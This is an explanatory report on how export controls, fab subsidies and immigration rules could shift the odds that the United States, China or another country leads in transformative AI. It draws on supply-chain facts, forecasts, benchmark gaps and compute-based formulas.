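# How fab subsidies, immigration rules and export controls could shift the odds that a given country leads in transformative AI

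## What does it mean for a country to lead in transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. No system has had an effect that large, though some leading AI companies expect one soon. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American firm that makes the Claude models, assumes that such systems will have arrived by 2028. Governments have started to treat where this happens first as a matter of national power. They pay companies to build chip factories, decide which foreign researchers may come and work, and ban the sale of certain chips and machines to rivals. How likely is each country to be ahead when transformative AI arrives, and how much could these policies change those odds?

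The United States and China have most of what a company needs to build transformative AI, so most of the argument is about them. But firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make products that neither country can easily do without.

### Transformative AI and AGI

The comparison with the industrial revolution comes from Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Other people use "transformative" more loosely. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) noted that at the low end the word covers the ordinary reorganisation of industries. He chose a definition in between, AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. The stricter test suits a forecast better, because someone could argue that existing systems already pass the loose one, which would leave nothing to predict.

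Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is often mentioned alongside transformative AI but is a different idea. Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, a list of open research questions, describe AGI by its abilities, as AI that can do everything a human can do but better, whereas transformative AI is identified by its effects on the world, such as a jump in the growth rate of global output. Either can come without the other. A system that did only chemical modelling might remake whole industries while failing at simple common-sense questions. Conversely, Dafoe allows that a system could reason across all domains but less well than an adult human, and such a system might change little. Slow permits, missing power lines and cautious customers could delay the effects of even a very good AGI for years. So the country with the best system when AGI is announced need not be the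 one that leads when AI transforms the economy.

### Where the question comes from

Researchers modelled AI races before they asked which country would win one. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of development teams that skimp on safety to finish first. Dafoe's 2018 agenda asked which countries were best placed to dominate the AI economy, what the United States could and would do to reinforce its lead, and how much it matters which country leads and whether its lead is large. The agenda lists research questions and gives no odds, and at the time there was hardly any data on who held which inputs.

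Later lists narrowed the question. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) asked how much one should value country A developing transformative AI before country B, since a good answer could direct billions of dollars. Barnard and Robertson asked how likely a Chinese lab is to develop it before an American one, and how long Chinese labs would need to catch up if they weren't first. The question is now a standard one, and the Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, treats the key inputs and the global supply chain as conditions that affect who will first deploy such systems.

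American policy on AI leadership took shape before research had established what leading would bring. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the idea of an AI race, describes how a general worry about misuse in 2021 and 2022 turned into a worry about China reaching AGI first. American policy then had an offensive side, promoting the country's own AI companies, and a defensive side, slowing China down, which began with the export controls of October 2022. The essay objects that nobody specified what advantages China would gain. The objection has some merit, because RAND, the American research institute, points out that people disagree on whether an AGI leader's head start would fade or could become permanent, and that much policy may assume one answer.

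### What counts as leading

A country can lead in AI in at least three senses. Its firms may develop the most capable system first. It may have the most AI in use, at home or among customers abroad. Or it may control a part of the supply chain that everyone else has to buy from.

China trails the United States in model capability but leads on one measure of adoption. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, put China's top models several months or more behind the best American ones. But Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers download models, and Alibaba's Qwen family had replaced Meta's Llama as the popular choice among open models. Downloads are only a rough measure of use because they are free, and Chan grants that American companies earn far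 more from their models. But he thinks Chinese policymakers care less about AGI than about cheap models, wide adoption and robots. If he is right, ranking countries by their most capable models misses much of what those policymakers are trying to do.

Anthropic divides the contest a little differently, into intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience. By resilience it means political stability through the economic upheaval. It ranks intelligence highest because capable models drive both military change and adoption, but it says a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster. Anthropic has a commercial stake, as it competes with the Chinese labs it wants the government to restrain.

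Below, "leading" on its own means having the most capable system first, as distinct from "leading in adoption" or "control of the supply chain". The lead is how many months one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's. If a Chinese model in September can do what an American one could do in March, the American lead is six months. The lead is hard to observe because firms do not make all their systems public. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, and it reports that Chinese labs have also begun to keep their best models private.

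Firms train AI models, so a country leads through the firms under its jurisdiction, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI for China. A government can tax a firm under its jurisdiction, license it, subsidise it, forbid it to sell to certain customers and, in an emergency, perhaps take it over. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American parent, counts here as American. A model that a Chinese company trains on rented chips in Malaysia counts as Chinese. A firm's lead benefits its government only to the extent that the government can use it, which is why Dafoe also asked when a state would intervene and what legal tools it would have.

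### What a leading model needs

Dafoe guessed that the key inputs were computing power, talent, data, insight and money. The list has held up well, with electricity as the main addition.

Compute is the computing power available for training, running and researching AI models. Researchers develop algorithms, the methods a model uses to learn and answer, and a better algorithm achieves the same result with less compute. Many Chinese labs, for example, use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. Chan interprets this as a response to scarce compute. Capital pays for the researchers, the chips and the electricity that runs them.

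The United States and China have different strengths. By Chan's figures, Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors, plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. China has the advantage in electricity supply. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, though about 80% of that was solar and wind, which do not run around the clock. In the United States, where developers complain of an energy bottleneck, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use roughly 9% of all electricity by 2030. Chan also reports that Chinese scientists made up as much as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

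People disagree about which input most determines who leads. Anthropic considers compute the most important and argues that better algorithms cannot replace it, because finding them takes many experiments, which require chips. Barnard and Robertson are less sure. They note that there were only a handful of leading labs even when many firms could afford to train a model, so something other than compute must have held the rest back. That is a fair point about the past, but it weakens as training costs rise. The dispute matters for policy because moving chips around does little if the scarce input is people.

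### How an AI chip gets made

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200. Making and using one takes six steps, and no country dominates all of them.

1. Engineers design the chip, laying out tens of billions of transistors in software. The United States dominates. Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and American firms write most of the design software as well. Huawei is the main designer in China.

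2. A factory needs lithography machines, which print the design onto a disc of silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company sells machines that use it, ASML in the Netherlands. Inside, a laser hits droplets of tin, the hot tin gives off light of a very short wavelength, and mirrors steer that light onto the silicon. Chinese factories cannot buy these machines. They use older deep ultraviolet equipment and expose the same layer several times over, which, as Chan explains, spoils more chips and raises the cost of those that work.

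3. The factory, or fab, builds up the chip layer by layer over several months. Taiwan dominates through TSMC, which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, meaning those that use the most advanced processes in volume production. Samsung in South Korea is a distant rival, and China's best hope is a firm called SMIC.

4. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory: memory chips in a stack that sits beside the processor. Without it the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. South Korea dominates through SK Hynix and Samsung, with the American firm Micron behind them. According to Anthropic, China cannot yet make this memory at scale.

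5. Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a common base with thousands of tiny connections. This is again mostly TSMC's business, and so Taiwan's.

6. Companies then install the finished chips by the thousand in a data centre, with cooling, networking and a great deal of electricity. Here the United States is far ahead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together hold less computing power than a single Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic.

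South Korea dominates the fourth step, yet the Carnegie Endowment could find no major AI data centre operating there. South Korean memory goes into data centres abroad. Such a position gives a government bargaining power, because it can hold up everyone further down the chain, but it does not give the country a leading model. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that democracies other than the United States should build up their part in the chip industry to gain that power.

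### Policy levers and default odds

A policy lever is a government measure that can change the odds of who leads. The three that matter here are fab subsidies, immigration rules and export controls, and each acts at a different point.

Fab subsidies are grants, loans and tax credits for companies that build fabs. They affect the third step of the chain, but slowly, because a fab takes years to build. Immigration rules affect the supply of researchers. The US rule that comes up most is the H-1B, the main temporary work visa for skilled foreigners. Export controls forbid sending a technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American controls, which cover several steps of the chain: finished chips, memory and the machines that fabs need. Subsidies increase what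 a country has at home, while export controls reduce what a rival can get. A visa can do both, since a researcher who moves to one country leaves another.

Measuring how much a policy change shifts the odds requires a baseline. The default odds are the probability that a country leads when transformative AI arrives if the policies in force in December 2026 stay as they are. They are a baseline for comparison rather than a political prediction, since governments will almost certainly change something before then.

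The date is there because policy has already partly shaped today's position. Chan attributes the Chinese labs' shortage of compute to American export controls as well as to a lack of capital. Anthropic goes further and claims that without the controls China would have had everything it needed to match or beat American models, though nobody can observe what would have happened. Any estimate of the odds made now already reflects the controls' effect, whatever its size, and the leaks in them, such as chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad.

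Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has an 80% chance of leading under today's rules and would have had a 70% chance if export controls had never existed. The 80% already includes the ten points the controls add, so adding another ten for "having export controls" would count them twice. A proposal to tighten the rules should be credited only with what it adds beyond 80%.

Repealing the controls would not bring the figure back to 70 either, because China would still have its own chip factories. Before 2023, Nvidia had 90% or more of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese-made chips had nearly 41% of it, according to figures from the market researcher IDC that Chan cites. The Chinese government was also funding domestic versions of almost every step in the supply chain by then.

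## What are the odds if policy stays as it is?

Most published forecasts estimate something close to the default odds but not the same. Traders bet on whether a Chinese model will top a public ranking, forecasters guess which company will build AGI first, and testing bodies measure how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. People often quote one of these as if it were another.

### Bets on a leaderboard

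Two online exchanges let people bet on whether a Chinese model will be the best in the world before the end of 2026. Both use Chatbot Arena to determine which model is best. On this website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A contract pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 8 cents implies a probability of roughly 8%.

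Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* stood at 8% on 20 May 2026. It pays out if a Chinese company's model has the highest text score at any point before the deadline, and a tie does not count. A similar contract on Kalshi, a rival exchange, stood at 12% on 8 June, according to Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*, a page on a trading app. Kalshi uses rank instead of score, and the Chinese model can share first place only with other Chinese models. Arena lets models share a rank when their scores are too close to separate, so Kalshi's condition is probably harder to meet, even though its price was higher.

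The three weeks between the two prices may explain some of the difference. The rest is probably noise, because hardly anyone trades these contracts. By 13 June, Polymarket had recorded 195 traders and about $25,000 in bets, so one determined buyer could have moved the price by several points.

The odds also depend heavily on the deadline. In May, Orrery, a site that tracks prediction markets, showed an earlier Polymarket contract with a 30 June deadline at 2%, even though that contract counted a tie as a yes. Traders thought a Chinese model had little chance of reaching the top in six weeks and a somewhat better chance in seven months, but neither price is much evidence about 2030.

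Both market prices, 8% and 12%, also date from before 16 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese release of the year. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had overtaken Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking and had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). It did not take first place overall. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts, without giving a probability, that a Chinese lab will top a major leaderboard, and reports that none had done so by July.

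### Forecasts of who builds AGI first

Metaculus is a website where people record forecasts without staking money. In November 2025, its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) had 61 forecasters. They gave Google's parent company Alphabet a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%, for a combined 74% for these three American companies.

The other 26% covers every other developer, including American firms such as xAI and Meta, so these forecasters gave China at most 26% and the United States at least 74%. If Chinese and American labs each accounted for half of the remainder, the United States would have 87% and China 13%. The Metaculus question had 98 forecasters by October 2026. On a related question, forecasters put the chance that the first AGI comes from a government project at 11%, so they mostly expect a company to build it.

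This is the closest thing to a published forecast of national leadership, but it is about AGI, and a country could reach AGI first without being ahead when AI transforms the economy.

A figure of 70% for the United States also circulates in online discussions. It comes from a statement that the United States is "much more likely" than China to create transformative AI first, especially if it arrives in the next 5 to 15 years, with "70%" written after it. A reader objected that this mixed up the overall chance of an American win with the chance if the technology comes soon. The writer agreed, and explained that he had written the claims first and then added his confidence in them. So the 70% is how sure he was that America was the clear favourite. Someone could be 70% sure of that and put America's chance at 85% or 65%, so the figure shouldn't be averaged with the others.

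Professional forecasting projects have mostly asked about things other than which country will lead in transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts made in late 2025 by AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, covering coding tests, hiring, company valuations and data centres. Its highlights include no forecast of which country will lead, but they give reason for caution about forecasts in this field. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard coding test in 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

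### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The largest recent survey on AI and world power gives no odds for any country. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents placed a slider between two descriptions of 2035, one in which two or three actors can build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and one in which dozens can. About 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion, and only 10% put the slider near the middle.

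The slider measures how many actors there are, not which countries they are in. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were left in 2035, the answer would be "concentrated" and the United States would have won outright. The answer would also be "concentrated" if one American and one Chinese company were left, though either country might be ahead. A "diffuse" answer wouldn't show which country leads either, because dozens of companies could build frontier systems while one stayed half a year ahead.

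The sample is also unusual. The council recruited from its own members and from partner institutes, 84% of those who gave a location were in North America, and 41% of those who gave an age were 65 or older. Answers differed widely by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, against 32% of those 65 and over. Brandt and Segal present the results as expert expectations and do not claim that they represent a wider population. The survey does show that informed people disagree about whether anyone will have a large lead in 2035, which is a reason to keep the range for the default odds wide.

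### How far behind are Chinese models?

The evidence on the present gap between American and Chinese models is much better. Most people who measure it give many models the same tests, estimate each model's overall ability, and look up when an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese model.

The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered only hacking skills. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), worked out where Kimi K3 stood on two indexes. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's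 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a newer comparison by Epoch's researchers.

| Source | Chinese models | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | Capabilities Index | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields, some of them private | About 8 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 |
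| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Preliminary score on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

CAISI explains its calculation most fully. It borrows a method that psychologists use for exams, item response theory, in which the models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

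p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit all the results, with equal weight for each of five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The American model closest to DeepSeek's in ability was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

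CAISI is part of one of the two competing governments, which is a reason for some caution. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch, which belongs to neither government, gets a similar average.

### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. V4 Pro looks about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, but eight months behind on CAISI's full set. It did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose questions are not public. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models (those anyone can download) trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models for a public test, either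 deliberately or by accident when its questions end up in the training data, so private tests are a better guide to how a model will do on work it has never seen.

How far behind a model appears also depends on the mix of subjects tested. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. Kimi K3 does best on these. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. It was about five months behind on Epoch's index, which covers a wider range of tasks and gives more weight to difficult tests.

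In hacking, Chinese models have been gaining on older American ones. UK AISI measured the gap for open models at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results, which also don't cover the most recent American jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by UK AISI and its American counterpart, placed Kimi K3 well below the newest American systems, though above GLM-5.2. Across subjects in general, Epoch AI found a hint of narrowing, with the best open models an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many leading open models are Chinese, but Epoch AI's figure compares open and closed models, so it can't stand in for the national gap.

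Some sources report the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June 2026, down from 9% in May. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a newspaper owned by the Chinese state, put the gap at around 3%. State of AI cites Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) for the conclusion that the gap in performance has "effectively closed". These claims are compatible with a lag of many months. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test in CAISI's set, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, so the Chinese model was about 6% worse. On a private test of abstract reasoning, they scored 46% and 79%, so it was about 42% worse. A test on which the best models all score above 90% has little room to show a difference, so an average over many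 such tests will show countries converging even if one stays eight months ahead.

Another problem is that all of these studies date a model by its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article from a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. The article adds about two months to the lead to correct for this, which is a personal estimate, but the direction is plausible. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. The correction will shrink if Chinese labs keep more of their best models private, as Anthropic says they have begun to do.

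The gap also jumps with each release. Days after Kimi K3 came out, the two countries looked nearly level on the Artificial Analysis index. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, so not all of the widening is real, but a single measurement from July or November would still misrepresent the year. Across the broader tests, the American lead in released models was probably 6 to 8 months at the end of 2026, and perhaps 8 to 10 months counting unreleased models.

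### What officials say

On 26 September, President Trump said the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. David Sacks, formerly his adviser on AI, had put the lead at six to nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* cites Sacks's figure alongside its own estimate of six and a half months.

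Sacks's figure fits the tests, but Trump's is longer than any of the broad measurements of 2026. Trump may have had secret information or unreleased models in mind. The length of the lead also depends on how one measures it. The usual method is to measure how long ago the Americans were where the Chinese are now. One can also estimate how long the Chinese will need to reach today's American level. By scaling01's projection, a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14 months. A lead of a year is therefore defensible by the second method, though that assumes the trend continues. None of these measurements supports a lead of two years.

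Both men were also making a case, Sacks citing a short lead to argue that "every month counts" and Trump citing a long one to explain why he did not want to open American AI to China. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people still believe China is catching up, despite a year of tests that kept showing it months behind. She thinks they confuse the frontier with China's other strengths, such as generating electricity or deploying AI. Those strengths might matter later, but they do not show that China's best models are closer to the frontier today.

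### From a gap to a probability

A leaderboard price, a gap in months and the default odds can differ widely even if all three are accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese model has a 10% chance of reaching first place on the leaderboard in each of the next five years. The chance that this happens at least once is about 41%. But if each spell at the top lasts a month, a Chinese model will be in first place less than 1% of the time, and the odds that it is there on the day transformative AI arrives are just as small. A contract that pays out if a Chinese model leads for a single day can therefore make China look much closer to leading than it is. The contract can also understate China's chances, because it expires at the end of 2026 and excludes anything China does later. Arena also measures only which answers people prefer, among models that companies have released. Neither contract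 uses Arena's correction for style, so a model can gain votes with longer or better-formatted answers.

How well the current gap predicts which country will lead depends on when transformative AI arrives. A seven-month lead would be very hard to overturn if it arrived in mid-2027, but would be weak evidence if it arrived in 2036, since both countries would have had nine years to build chips, train people and change their laws. Forecasters disagree widely on the date; on Metaculus, the median for the first general AI system was November 2030. In Epoch's data, the lead has ranged from 4 to 14 months, but it has never disappeared since 2023.

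The default odds combine the two. Estimating them means guessing how large the gap will be on an unknown future date, including models the public has not seen, if the rules of December 2026 stay in place. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government had recently tightened its restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, and suggests that this, together with stronger American defences against copying, could widen the gap to nine months. Most of the tests above were too early to pick up any such effect.

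### A range for the default odds

The following ranges are a judgement drawn from this evidence and not a published forecast:

- United States: 75 to 90%
- China: 9 to 23%
- Everyone else: 1 to 3%

A middle estimate would be 83% for the United States, 15% for China and 2% for everyone else.

The Metaculus forecast, a reasonable starting point, gave three American firms a combined 74%, and adding a fair share for other American firms brings the national total into the 80s. The measured gap supports this estimate. American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, despite the surprise of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and then Kimi K3, and their lead at the end of 2026 was close to its average. Anyone who puts China at 30% or more must expect a change that these measurements do not yet show.

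The evidence doesn't justify a probability above 90%. The Metaculus crowd is small, experts have underestimated the speed of AI progress, and half of the Council on Foreign Relations' respondents expect dozens of actors to be able to build frontier systems by 2035. Kimi K3 also showed how quickly a Chinese lab can catch up in a valuable field such as coding. The figure for all other countries is low because no company from a third country has reached the frontier since 2023, and because scaling01 is probably right that Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown little interest in doing so.

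Much of the width of the American range comes from uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who expects it by 2028 should put the odds of an American lead near 90%, because there is little time for a lead of more than half a year to disappear. The odds should be near 75%, or lower, for someone who expects it after 2035.

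## How does computing power turn into a lead, and a lead into odds?

Test scores and forecasts provide rough estimates of the American lead and the odds, but they don't show how much a policy change would move either. Compute is the best place to start working that out, because subsidies and export controls both affect it and chips are easier to count than talent or ideas.

### Who has the compute

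Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do twice as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* implies about 20 million, since it estimates Google's share at around 5 million, a quarter of the total.

Most AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went there and about 10% went to China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap has been widening. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's yearly figures, puts the US share of new compute at 60 to 63% from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were less powerful.

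China's total is much harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates, made separately by two writers. One added up shipments, domestic production, smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI services need and got 2.8 million. The second estimate relies on a guess that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. Its writer thinks anything from 10 to 30% is possible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch's figures imply a total of about 2 million, and its estimate of smuggled chips alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

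Rented chips explain part of the difference. Customs records show where a chip is, so a chip in Thailand counts as Thai even if a Chinese lab trains on it. Counted by location, the United States has about 7 times as much compute as China. ChinaTalk's totals, which include rented chips, put the ratio nearer 5. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts it at about 10. A reasonable middle value is 8.

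Counting operations per second also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. China has trouble getting the best memory, so counting only operations per second probably understates the American advantage in running models.

### How many firms share it

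No country trains a model with all its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total number of chips the five largest American developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
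| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they had about 6 million, less than a third of the world's stock. Google and Meta use many of their chips for other products, and Google rents some to other companies. Even OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training in 2025.

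China's total stock (2 to 2.8 million) is therefore larger than OpenAI's. If Beijing could give all of it to one lab, that lab would have more compute than any American lab had at the end of 2025. But the chips belong to rival companies, come in incompatible types and already run chatbots, recommendation systems and surveillance. Chinese labs are small compared with American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

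If the national ratio is 8, the ratio between the leading labs could thus be 10 or more, or near 1 if China pooled its chips and the United States did not. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does not yet cover Chinese developers, so nobody can check the ratio between labs well.

### Electricity and money

China generated about as much electricity as the United States in 2010 and more than twice as much in 2025, according to the Institute for Progress. A new American transmission line takes about ten years to plan, permit and build. One training run could need between 4 and 14 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the about 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI's entire computing fleet drew at the end of 2025.

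Plentiful power makes inferior chips more usable. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts to run 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts for each. OpenAI's fleet uses about 1.1 kilowatts for each. A Chinese firm with Huawei chips therefore needs roughly twice as much electricity for the same computation, which China's grid can supply. But the Huawei data centre has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and extra power would not change that without extra chips. American firms, by contrast, can buy chips faster than utilities can connect them. If many of those chips sat idle, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall even if Chinese supply stayed the same.

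American companies have more money to spend on computing power than Chinese ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that the big American cloud companies will make about $764 billion in capital investments in 2026, 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for their Chinese counterparts. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they have less income to spend on new chips.

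Chinese firms also get less compute for their money. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese firms. The essay reports a fourfold gap in spending on chips in 2025, which becomes a more than sixfold gap in compute at those prices. Much of that gap would remain even if Chinese firms could buy any chip they wanted, unless access to better chips also attracted more investment.

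### From a ratio to months

The calculation that follows is illustrative. It treats effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) as the only thing that determines how good a country's best AI system is. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, both use equally good algorithms, and R stays constant. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold. If that grows by a factor of G each year, the wait in months is

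lead = 12 × ln(R) / ln(G),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If R = 8, compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms add a further threefold gain, then G is 15 and the lead is about 9 months. With R = 4, the lead is about 6 months. Each doubling of R adds the same number of months, so going from 8 to 16 adds no more time than going from 2 to 4, although it takes many more chips.

Fivefold annual growth in compute now looks too fast. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's stock of compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so fourfold is a fair figure for a leading lab. Applying it to Chinese labs is an assumption, and so is the threefold annual gain from algorithms. With these inputs, G is 4 × 3 = 12, a compute ratio of 8 gives a lead of 10 months, and each doubling of the ratio adds 3.3 months.

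When growth is slower, the same ratio gives a longer lead, because the follower takes more time to reach the leader's current level. The compute of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that top labs have outpaced the overall supply by taking a larger share of it, which they can't do indefinitely. If their compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, G would be 7.5 and a ratio of 8 would give a lead of about 12 months.

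Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress analysis that provides a partial check on the formula. It estimates that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would be worth a lead of about 13 months if Chinese labs could not copy American models, and the formula gives 13.4 months.

### From months to odds

The lead on the day transformative AI arrives could be longer or shorter than the formula predicts. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the leader is still ahead is

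odds = Φ(lead / σ).

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. σ (sigma) is the uncertainty, in months, from everything that compute does not explain, such as a breakthrough, a theft or a war over Taiwan. With σ = 9, the first pair of leads, 9 and 6 months, gives odds of about 85% and 75%, and the updated growth rate raises them to 87% and 77%. These odds cover only the United States and China, and leave out the small chance that a third country leads.

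The σ of 9 months is a judgement. The measured gap has stayed between 4 and 14 months since 2023, which on its own would suggest a smaller σ, but surprises add up over time. If the lead drifts at random by about 4 months in a typical year, the uncertainty after t years is 4√t months, or about 6 months after two years, 9 after five and 13 after ten. A lead of 7 months, the measured average, would then give odds of 89% at two years, 78% at five and 71% at ten. A σ of 9 therefore suits someone who expects transformative AI in about five years.

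The formula gives a lead of 10 months. Tests of released models show a lead of 6 to 8 months, and counting unreleased models would raise that to 8 to 10. A likely reason the formula's figure is on the high side is that it leaves out copying, which shortens a lead.

### What a follower can copy

Published research spreads quickly. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first. But a follower must work out which parts of a method matter and then train a model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving its own models in the meantime. American labs also read Chinese papers and can study Chinese open models. Most of the top American models are closed,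 so open releases probably help American labs at least as much as Chinese ones.

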